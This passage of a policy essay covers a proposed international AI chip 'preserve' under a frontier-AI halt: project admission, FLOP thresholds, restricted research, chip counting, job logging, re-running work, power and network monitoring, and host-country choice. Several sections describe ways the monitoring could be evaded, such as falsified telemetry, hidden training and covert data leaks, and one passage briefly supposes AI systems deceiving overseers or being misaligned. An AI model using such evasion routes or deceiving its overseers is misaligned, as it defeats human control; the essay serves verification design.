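Nobody has proposed a facility exactly like this, but several plans are similar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote research, share benefits and check compliance, while a companion agreement would deny advanced chips to states that lacked certified regulation. Access to chips would therefore be the reward for joining, and a preserve could offer the same reward. Belfield also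 proposes a joint facility, but it is a project of the United States and its allies to build frontier AI, and agreements with adversaries come only in its fifth and last phase.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Ho and colleagues proposed four kinds of institution in 2023, each with precedents in existing international organisations. One, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers shared computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. Its daily work would be much like a preserve's, but the proposal assumes that frontier development continues outside it.

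China has gone further by founding an organisation. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 states, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, had compared its planned design with fourteen other AI governance bodies and instruments. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and the new organisation scored one out of five. The plans did not yet define who would pay or who would decide. The signing has since settled who the founding members are. Even so, a body that is based in Shanghai and aims to spread access to AI is an unlikely owner for chips that the United States would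 have to surrender.

The dialogue that Washington and Beijing set up in September 2026 is much less ambitious. Chinese officials do appear to take the largest risks more seriously than before. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

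### From application to trained model

Suppose a group of biologists wants to train a DNA model the size of the smaller version of Evo 2. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that this version has 6.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. To match it, the biologists would need about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, which falls between the draft agreement's two thresholds and so requires approval.

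Applicants would first compete for time, as scientists already do on public supercomputers. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, allocates up to 60% of the time on the department's largest machines, at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Researchers from any country can apply to its yearly call. Panels of outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and staff at the computing centres judge whether its code can use the machine well. Winners receive node-hours, each of which is an hour on one of the machine's many linked computers. The centres can take back unused time.

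Unlike INCITE, EuroHPC has to divide computing time among rival governments, because the European Union and participating states use it to buy supercomputers together. The Union receives time on each machine in proportion to its share of the cost, up to half, and the states that paid the rest divide the remainder. A preserve could likewise award half its time on merit and split the rest among its members. National shares would give each government a visible return, but projects given time from those shares would need the same risk review as all the others.

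These programmes have no equivalent of that review. Belfield suggests that a developer submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does, and that regulators approve the run beforehand, as they do rocket launches and some biological experiments. The biologists would have to explain what their model might do besides its stated purpose, whether it could help someone design a pathogen, and whether their training method would also work on language. A separate panel should judge their answers, because scientists who admire a project are poorly placed to refuse it.

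If both panels agreed, the biologists would get an allowance in FLOP as well as in time, because hours alone are a bad measure of risk. A node of Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, has a 16-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At a utilisation of 0.4, an award of 500,000 node-hours could supply about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of AI training, which is more than the draft's upper limit, but the same hours spent simulating a turbulent gas would involve no AI training. The biologists need about 65,000 chip-hours, or two weeks on 200 H100s, and reviewers would add a margin for failed starts. Reviewers should also count all of a model's earlier training, or applicants could exceed the limit through a series of modest requests.

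For any run above 10²² FLOP, the draft agreement requires the applicant to hand over all training code, all training data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. Staff of the technical body read the data under supervision, and a log records their access. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. The technical body can approve small adjustments in advance, so the biologists do not have to stop each time they change a setting.

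During the run, monitors compare what the chips are doing with what the inspectors approved. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The last decision, what to do with the finished model, is the hardest to reverse. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and data to everyone. A preserve could do that with harmless models and keep the others in custody, letting outside scientists send questions without receiving the weights. It could also publish a model's output instead of the model, as Google DeepMind and a European institute have done with AlphaFold by posting more than 200 million predicted protein structures that biologists can look up without running the model. But anyone who seized the preserve could take the models in custody, so it should delete those that nobody is using.

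### Which scientific models would pass

The draft agreement's thresholds can be tested on existing models. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores (64 chips) of Google's third-generation AI hardware. In that time the chips could have performed 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at full speed, or about 3 × 10²¹ at a utilisation of 0.4, and AlphaFold 2 would need no approval in either case. The weather model in *GraphCast* (2022) was trained for about four weeks on 32 chips of the next generation. That gives 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the same utilisation and 2.1 × 10²² at full speed, so whether it would need approval depends on how efficiently the training used the chips.

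The other figures below come from Brixi and colleagues, except the one for the smaller Evo 2, which comes from the rule of thumb. ESM3 and xTrimo are protein models, and Evo 1 is an earlier DNA model. The times are for H100s at a utilisation of 0.4.

| Model | Training FLOP | Status under the draft | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 2 hours |
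| GraphCast | 0.9–2.1 × 10²² | Borderline | 6–15 hours |
| Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10²² | Approval needed | 9 hours |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 9.4 × 10²² | Approval needed | 3 days |
| xTrimo, largest version | 6 × 10²³ | Approval needed | 17 days |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exemption | 31 days |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exemption | 65 days |

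ESM3's published training compute exceeds the limit by only 7%. The model has 98 billion parameters, and Brixi and colleagues list 771 billion tokens of data, for which the rule of thumb gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well within the limit. The published total is more than twice as high, probably because the model was trained on much of its data several times. Inspectors who saw only the size of the model and its dataset would have approved it, which is a good reason to demand the training code.

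The draft lets the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either the United States or China can veto an exemption. The two prohibited models, ESM3 and Evo 2, could plausibly qualify.

The last column is also relevant to how many chips to keep. A preserve of 1,000 chips could train the larger Evo 2 in about two months and AlphaFold 2 in a few hours. Scientists would need more than that in practice, because they run many trial versions and then use the finished models heavily. But the largest training runs in biology do not by themselves justify a stock of 10,000 chips.

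### The article on restricted research

FLOP limits apply to the size of a run. Article VIII of the draft applies to what researchers may study, whatever the size. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", ASI being artificial superintelligence. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the computing it needs;
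- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, sorts restricted work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which the parties must not fund, host, teach or publish. In an emergency the Director-General can change the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

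Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. They cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless officials release it.

Evo 2 is a good test of the article because its subject is clearly permitted. Brixi and colleagues trained it using a new model design, StripedHyena 2. At the size of the larger Evo 2, this design ran up to 1.3 times as fast as a highly optimised transformer on sequences of 16,000 tokens, and three times as fast on sequences of a million. The inspectors would have had to stop the project because a new design is not on the list of approved techniques. Reviewers would then have had to decide whether a biology project had also produced a restricted advance in AI, since a design that handles long strings of DNA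 might handle long texts too. The project could have gone ahead with a standard transformer, but it would have used more chip time, which may be acceptable for a preserve with time to spare.

### General-purpose models, dangerous biology and alignment research

General-purpose language models produced major mathematical results in 2026, so mathematicians would have a strong claim on the preserve. They could not train such a model there, because the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is about a thousand times the draft's upper limit. But they mostly need to run models, and the draft allows them to use existing ones. It also allows further training of older models up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval required above 10²² FLOP.

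However, a captor could use the same model for AI research. One safeguard is to accept only problems written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step, and to release only proofs that pass the check. This would make it harder to smuggle out a plan for a better training method. But it would also exclude the many problems that nobody has yet formalized, and a few theorems would still be dangerous. A much faster way to multiply matrices, for example, would speed up nearly all AI training. Whether the preserve should keep a strong general model at all depends on how well the monitors can destroy its weights along with the chips.

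FLOP is a poor guide to the danger of biological models. Brixi and colleagues excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, from Evo 2's training data. In tests, the model's scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses work, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were close to random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may undo the protection. Such training could be small enough to need no approval under the draft, and Evo 2's weights are already public.

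A preserve cannot recall Evo 2, but it can avoid adding to the problem. For biology projects, its risk panel would have to review the data requested and the functions to be predicted, even when the run is tiny. The panel would need biosecurity specialists, whom an agreement about superintelligence might not otherwise employ. The preserve could also keep the weights of risky models in custody and screen outsiders' queries.

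Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Scher and colleagues list a strong record of solving alignment problems among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so banning this research would leave the halt with no planned end. But allowing it also carries a risk, because alignment methods have made AI systems more capable before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly, began largely as safety research and helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

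The draft's whitelist makes this harder. A new way of training a model to be honest would not be on the list, so nobody could try it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI systems can safely take over alignment research. They argue that early systems may be unable to solve the problem and that more capable ones may be misaligned.

Much alignment work needs no new training, though. Researchers can examine an existing model's internals, test how it behaves under pressure, or try to catch it deceiving its overseers. A preserve could approve such studies readily and allow new training methods only on small models, with the results going first to the risk panel. These limits would leave open whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, which is the most important question to answer before lifting a halt.

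### Strict or permissive admission

The first argument for strict admission is that nobody can take back a published method. Wrongly approving a project could shorten the breakout time of every state with hidden chips, while wrongly refusing one would hold back some science, perhaps for only a year. Reviewers also cannot judge a model from its description because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. Applicants also have a strong incentive to present general work as work on a particular application.

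Supporters of permissive admission can answer that a preserve which refuses most interesting work has no reason to exist, and that its members would soon ask why they were guarding it. They can also argue that refused scientists might take their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, many of whom would lose their jobs in a halt. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their knowledge. A preserve could do the same for AI researchers, and monitors would learn a good deal about the field from their presence.

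The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the danger lies mainly in new training methods and released weights, and much less in the choice of subject. Reviewers could therefore be lenient with projects that apply an approved method to proteins, storms or new alloys, and stricter when a project involves a new method or the release of a powerful model. They would still face hard cases such as Evo 2, and would sometimes get them wrong. They should start strict, because they can approve a rejected project later but cannot undo a release.

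## Checking that the chips run only approved work

Once reviewers have approved a project, the monitors have to make sure that every chip is still in the building and is running only the approved work. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice tracking objects, but checking what a chip computes is a newer and harder problem.

### Counting the chips

When the chips arrive, monitors from rival member states start the count by jointly recording each chip's serial number, the server that holds it and where that server is in the building. Because labels can be faked, the monitors also have each chip run a test calculation, and check its answer and speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such inspections are feasible right away. *Summary*, a plain-language account of that paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares them to the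 visits under the START nuclear treaties.

Between counts, the monitors rely on seals, cameras and control of the doors. A seal is a numbered tag that someone has to break to open a server. It can show that someone opened the server but not what they did inside, and a skilled forger might replace it. Cankaya's 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore treats seals as only one layer of protection. In its design, monitors continuously record who enters and leaves and which devices they touch, and they inspect the seals at random.

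None of this requires new technology. The main cost is staff, since it takes about five people to keep one post occupied day and night. Staffing ten posts at $150,000 a person would cost $7.5 million a year, less than the preserve's electricity.

Spot inspections test whether the seals, cameras and guards have worked. If a fraction p of the chips is missing or swapped, and inspectors check k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If someone has swapped 1% of 10,000 chips, a check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one swapped chip, and finding one is enough to justify a full count. The table gives the chance of detection for other cases.

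| Chips swapped, out of 10,000 | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A single round of checks can easily miss small losses, but repeated rounds make up for this. If inspectors draw a new sample of 300 chips every month, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one of ten swapped chips within a year.

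The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose individual chips. A standard server holds eight, so opening 38 servers would expose about 300 chips, but this would be a weaker check if someone had replaced whole servers. The 100 swapped chips would then sit in only 13 of the preserve's 1,250 servers, and inspectors would have about a 33% chance of opening at least one of them. They would have to open about 260 servers to get back to 95%.

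A preserve of this size is also small enough for one team to count every chip in about five working weeks, at ten minutes a server. The team could do a full count every year and check random samples in between. Losing 100 chips would not be a disaster in itself, because a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 400 years on them. But they could pass the draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months.

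### Spares, repairs and retired chips

Chips are more likely to be diverted during repairs than stolen outright. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a preserve of 10,000 chips would have around 900 such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but some chips would have to be removed from their servers, and a technician elsewhere may be able to repair a chip that the preserve's technician wrote off. If half of those faults each led to a working chip ending up elsewhere, the preserve would lose about 2,250 chips in five years, nearly a quarter of its stock.

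Spare chips carry a similar risk. They run no jobs, so no failed job would reveal that one was missing. The monitors should keep spares in a sealed cage, include them in every count and record each one that moves into a server.

Repairs should take place on site, and no chip should leave the building intact. The draft agreement requires inspectors to certify the destruction of each broken chip. Monitors from at least two rival states should watch the destruction and check the chip's serial number against the inventory. Manufacturers usually want faulty parts back before they replace them under warranty, so the preserve would have to buy its own replacements. Even if all 900 faults required a new chip, this would cost $27 million a year, which is expensive but affordable.

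### Keeping a record of every job

To check what the chips are doing, the monitors first need a precise statement of what the chips should be doing. For each job, the preserve's software logs the code, data, settings, chips used and times. During training, it also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.

For every file in the log, the monitors keep a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so scientists can't rewrite the log later without the monitors noticing. The monitors can hold the hashes without seeing the research, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file.

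*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could use such logs for "compute accounting". They check that the log is accurate, add up the chip-hours it explains, and ask whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If idle time and failed starts left 2% of them unexplained, the gap would be 144,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Five months of such gaps could hide a run above the draft agreement's upper limit, so the monitors would have to explain idle time as carefully as working time.

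Logging is inexpensive and mature, since supercomputing centres already record jobs in order to share out time. Logs can expose jobs that exceed their allowance or use code that the reviewers did not approve. But a false entry looks the same as a true one, so logs alone cannot prove what the chips ran.

### Re-running random parts of a job

The most direct way to test the log is to repeat some of the work. Suppose the biologists train a model like the smaller Evo 2 for two weeks on 200 chips. They save a checkpoint every two minutes, about 10,000 in all, and give the monitors a hash of each. The monitors then choose 300 of the two-minute intervals at random. For each one, they load the starting checkpoint, run the logged code on the logged data, and compare the result with the ending checkpoint.

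If 1% of the intervals contained something other than the logged work, the monitors would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, just as with swapped chips. The re-runs would take 2,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the original job. The checkpoints would fill roughly 800 terabytes, but the preserve could delete most of them after the check.

The same arithmetic applies to much longer records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 random checks would reveal a false-reporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however long the record is. The fraction of the record that needs checking therefore shrinks as the preserve does more work.

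The result of a re-run has to match the original exactly, or nearly so. This is difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya demonstrated exact replay with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The computer that repeats the work should not receive the claimed answer, since compromised hardware could copy it.

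Re-running also requires hardware that rival governments trust, and Cankaya doubts they will ever agree on a single chip. The working paper instead proposes that at least three computers from separate sources run the same check and compare results, with one trusted by each side and one by a third party. In a preserve, the United States and China could each supply one of the computers.

This method confirms that the logged work took place, but it can't detect unlogged jobs. It may also fail if someone has designed the code or data to deceive the check, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem.

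Memory wipes can narrow the gap. Before a new project starts, the monitors fill a server's memory with random numbers and then ask for some of them back, which shows there is no room left for a hidden program or dataset. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports first experiments on Nvidia H200 chips by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Wiping a newer GB200 server is estimated to take about 24 hours, almost all of it spent on slow disks. Without the disks it would take about 43 minutes, so a preserve could buy servers without disks and keep all its data in a separate storage system.

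### Measuring power

Power sensors can help find unlogged work, because every calculation uses electricity. In a training step, the chips make predictions, work out how to correct the model's weights, and apply the corrections. This last phase mostly moves data in and out of memory, which gives the chip's power draw a recognisable pattern. A model that is only answering questions doesn't go through this phase.

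In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They caution that such a probe needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. These requirements are a serious obstacle in a company's data centre but not in a preserve.

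The chips' built-in sensors offer a cheaper alternative. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses their readings to detect hidden training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, without slowing the chips down. However, software on the machine reports those readings, so whoever controls the software could falsify them.

Monitors can look for anything that differs from the approved work, rather than looking specifically for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on an H200 in November. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current while it was idle or running a small language model, and fitted software to those recordings. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

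This is an impressive result from one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, but a preserve would be much harder to monitor. Kimpson's recordings of approved work have to cover every permitted activity, and a preserve would run dozens of different projects. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The recordings also have to span several days, because a recording from one session often failed to match the same work on another day.

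More importantly, much of a preserve's approved work is training. Kimpson found that power monitoring can miss other training if its reference recordings contain training. One solution would be to keep separate halls for training and for running finished models. The monitors could then use power monitoring in the hall for finished models and rely mainly on re-running work in the training hall.

At Kimpson's sampling rate, 10,000 probes would also generate about 345 terabytes of data a day, so small computers beside the racks would have to analyse the measurements immediately and keep only the suspicious ones.

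It is even harder to tell from power how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

P = r × F + P₀

The measured power is P = P₀ + rF, where P₀ is the power used by cooling and other overheads, r is the energy per operation, and F is the number of operations per second. Monitors can measure only P. Because r depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, the same power reading could come from many different amounts of computing.

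Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the computing that could be hidden from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the monitors re-run the declared work.

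If 5.9% of the computation could also go undetected at a preserve of 10,000 H100s, that would be about 5 × 10²² operations a day. This would be enough to exceed the draft agreement's upper limit in about three weeks, though a run the size of Grok 4's would take 27 years. Power meters are therefore a useful addition to re-running the work, but they miss too much to replace it.

One meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same team, develops a method for using such a meter. In simulations, the method could detect training hidden among other work, but it still needs a test in a real data centre.

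### Monitoring and limiting the network

Monitors can also check the traffic on cables by using network taps, which copy it without interrupting it. The technology is mature, and the German stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap and record its traffic. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could retrofit taps to any AI data centre.

Adapting taps to a treaty is harder, because each side suspects the other's equipment. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Glass fibre splitters send a copy of the gateway's output to the data centre's operator, who can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. The inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash and check it in a secure room. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a demonstration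 device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

The gateway would not stop hidden work inside the building, but it would make it difficult to get the results out. Controlling what leaves is easier in a preserve than in a commercial data centre, which may serve millions of customers. A preserve could do without an outgoing internet connection, because results can be small enough to carry out by hand. The weights of the smaller Evo 2, for example, take up about 13 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick. Scientists would send in their jobs over a one-way link, and monitors would inspect the results before anyone carried them out.

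Some information might still leak through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, the weights of the smaller Evo 2 model would take more than three years to leak.

Monitors could also limit the speed of the links between chips, which would hinder large training runs but still let the chips run finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If the slow links carried 100 megabits a second, a group that produced 100,000 tokens a second would need only about 3 megabits a second to send out its text. But groups that train one model together normally exchange a correction for every weight after each step. For a model with a trillion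 weights, one exchange over the slow links would take about 44 hours, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

This limit would do little harm to science. At the utilisation assumed for the breakout times, one group of 128 chips could train AlphaFold 2 in about 16 hours and the smaller Evo 2 in three weeks. The larger Evo 2 would take about 17 months, so a few projects would need an exception. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take about 300 years.

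According to the paper, engineers could probably build such limits with minor changes to existing technology, and monitors would not need to read any code. But the limits would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication. They also would not stop each group of chips from running a capable model, and someone who seized the building could install faster cables.

### The 2025 reports and the advantages of a shared site

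Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that states could eventually have confidence in such a system, but that violators could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The methods based on people need little preparation, but their success depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A preserve's mixed international staff should make loyal accomplices harder to find.

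*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise finds that most of its methods need years of research before they can be used, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is a strong argument for a preserve, where monitors can open any server on any day.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They propose that states install special-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and build a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have inspected and trust. That centre would check computations from elsewhere without revealing their contents. They think this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

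They also think that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. A joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. A preserve would be such an institution, but it would also have to enforce rules about computation, so their positive assessment of pooling applies to only part of its work. Most earlier pooling agreements also involved lower stakes.

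*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and finds that states can probably control chips inside monitored facilities, but that hidden chips become very difficult to detect as fewer are needed for a violation. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for gathering chips into monitored facilities. If monitoring leaves too much doubt, the monitors can cut the power to such a facility from one point.

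A shared site also removes much of the need for secrecy. Cankaya's design is elaborate because it assumes a government that wants to hide military work and commercial secrets from a rival's inspectors. A preserve can ban both from its machines. Monitors could then read most of the code and data directly, and use hashes only to guard against later changes.

The technical methods still need tests against skilled opponents. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to install monitoring on two servers with eight H100s each and have an independent team attack it. The team will publish its results even if the monitoring fails. Lucid Computing cautions that the system will not be good enough for a treaty. It also cites an assessment by Amodo Design, which rates physical security, tap installation and the security of the hardware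 that re-runs computations as behind schedule. A preserve that opened soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people to check what its chips run.

### Confidential research and monitors who spy

Even with national secrets banned, some projects would involve confidential information. Medical researchers may need patients' records, companies may want to protect new compounds, and biologists may have data that would help someone design a pathogen. The preserve could refuse all such projects, but it would then lose some of the most useful medical research.

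Cankaya's secure room is a compromise. The confidential data goes to the three separately sourced computers, which have no other connection to the outside. They re-run the work and release little more than whether it passed, and only if their results match. This can still leak a little information, because a computer rigged to cause a fault can send one bit to anyone waiting for the result. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

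Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place as claimed without revealing its private inputs, might one day make the room unnecessary. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip could process them in well under a second. Such proofs may soon be practical for checking occasional samples, but they are far too slow for a whole training run.

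The monitors are a security risk too, because they would have access to the preserve's restricted research, including training methods that their own governments might want. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The revelation in 1999 badly damaged the inspectors' reputation for independence.

Cankaya suggests inspection teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. A preserve could pair monitors from rival states, keep personal electronics outside and log every file the monitors open. Guards can stop a monitor from carrying out a model's weights, but the monitor could still remember an idea such as a better training method, which may be short enough to describe in a paragraph. The preserve should therefore let very few people read the details of restricted AI research, even though fewer readers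 also means fewer chances to spot a violation.

### Disputed alarms

Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours came from one chip. If 10,000 chips had the same rate, the monitors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce about 27 a day. Monitors would have to combine signals from many chips, because a large hidden job should affect hundreds of them at once.

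A genuine alarm may not reveal much either. According to Kimpson, it means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also reacted to a training job that discarded all its results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

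Re-runs have clearer outcomes. If the scientists can't produce the data behind a hash, they have failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false log or a technical fault, such as a flipped bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a violator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. Treating every mismatch as cheating would be just as harmful as always accepting that excuse, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement.

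Member states should therefore agree on a procedure before the first alarm. The monitors could pause the job, save its logs and checkpoints, and have both rivals re-run the disputed part on their own hardware. If the results still differed, they could open the servers and test the chips. Cankaya leaves the details to negotiators, but rightly says that the procedure must conclude that the cause was either error or bad faith.

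A pause is much less disruptive in a preserve than in a company's data centre, since no customers are waiting and the scientists can resume from their last checkpoint. The monitors can therefore make their alarms fairly sensitive. But a government could use repeated alarms to obstruct a rival's research, so the procedure needs a deadline, after which the job restarts unless the monitors have found evidence against it.

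## Choosing a host country

All of this checking depends on the host state, whose police control the road to the building. Neutrality, the usual criterion for choosing a host, has little bearing on whether a government would seize the chips in peacetime. In international law, a neutral state stays out of other states' wars and keeps their armies off its territory. Neutrality has not reliably kept armies out either. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 despite a treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality, and Britain occupied neutral Iceland in 1940, mainly to stop Germany from getting there first.

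Rivals also disagree about who is neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia said Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. During the Cold War, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Many of them trusted the firm partly because it was Swiss.

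### What a preserve needs from its host

A suitable host state would:

- gain little from seizing the chips;
- be unable to use them easily;
- be able to protect them from everyone else;
- admit monitors and researchers from rival powers at all times.

These requirements often conflict. A small state with no AI industry has little use for the chips, but a neighbour's army could overrun it in days. Norway was in a similar position in 1940. It had no bomb programme, but its Vemork plant was the world's main producer of heavy water, a material useful in some nuclear reactors. Germany conquered the country that spring and ran the plant for nearly three years before Norwegian commandos wrecked its equipment.

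A strong army makes conquest of the host country less likely, but the soldiers defending the site would be in the best position to seize it. Skilled local engineers can keep the chips running for scientists, but they could also do so for anyone who seized the site. An alliance with the United States deters attackers, but it would also give China reason to see the preserve as an American outpost.

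A host would also be more tempted to misuse the chips than their price of about $300 million suggests, because under a halt, 10,000 H100s might be the largest working cluster anywhere. A host that could not use them itself could lend them to a great power in return for weapons or debt relief. Member states should therefore judge each candidate together with its closest partner. For example, Mongolia could not train a frontier model by itself, but it could let Chinese engineers train one there.

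### Power and location

At about 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips need 14 MW, roughly as much as a large factory. Nearly any country could supply that. A preserve of 100,000 chips would need 140 MW, or 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 6% of Iceland's electricity use and more than a tenth of Mongolia's.

Commercial rankings of data-centre locations are a poor guide to where a preserve should go. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that speed matters most to companies, because a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Its ranking puts the United States and the United Arab Emirates at the top and Germany last. A preserve has no customers waiting, so it could accept a slow grid connection. It could also accept expensive electricity, since doubling the price would add only about $12 million a year for 10,000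 chips.

The preserve would need two separate grid connections, backup generators, cold air or water for cooling, and an airport within reach. The site should be far from borders and coasts and have little risk of earthquakes. It could be far from its users, because scientists would submit jobs remotely and could wait for the results.

A host can always cut off the electricity, which would stop the science but do little other harm. Seizing the preserve would be worse, because the host would also get the power supply that the members had built for the preserve. If some of that power or its fuel came from another country, the other members might be able to cut it off.

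The type of hardware matters too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that H100s are small enough to smuggle, whereas much larger processors, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are harder to steal. If the chips were hard to move, anyone who seized them would have to use them at a known location.

### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

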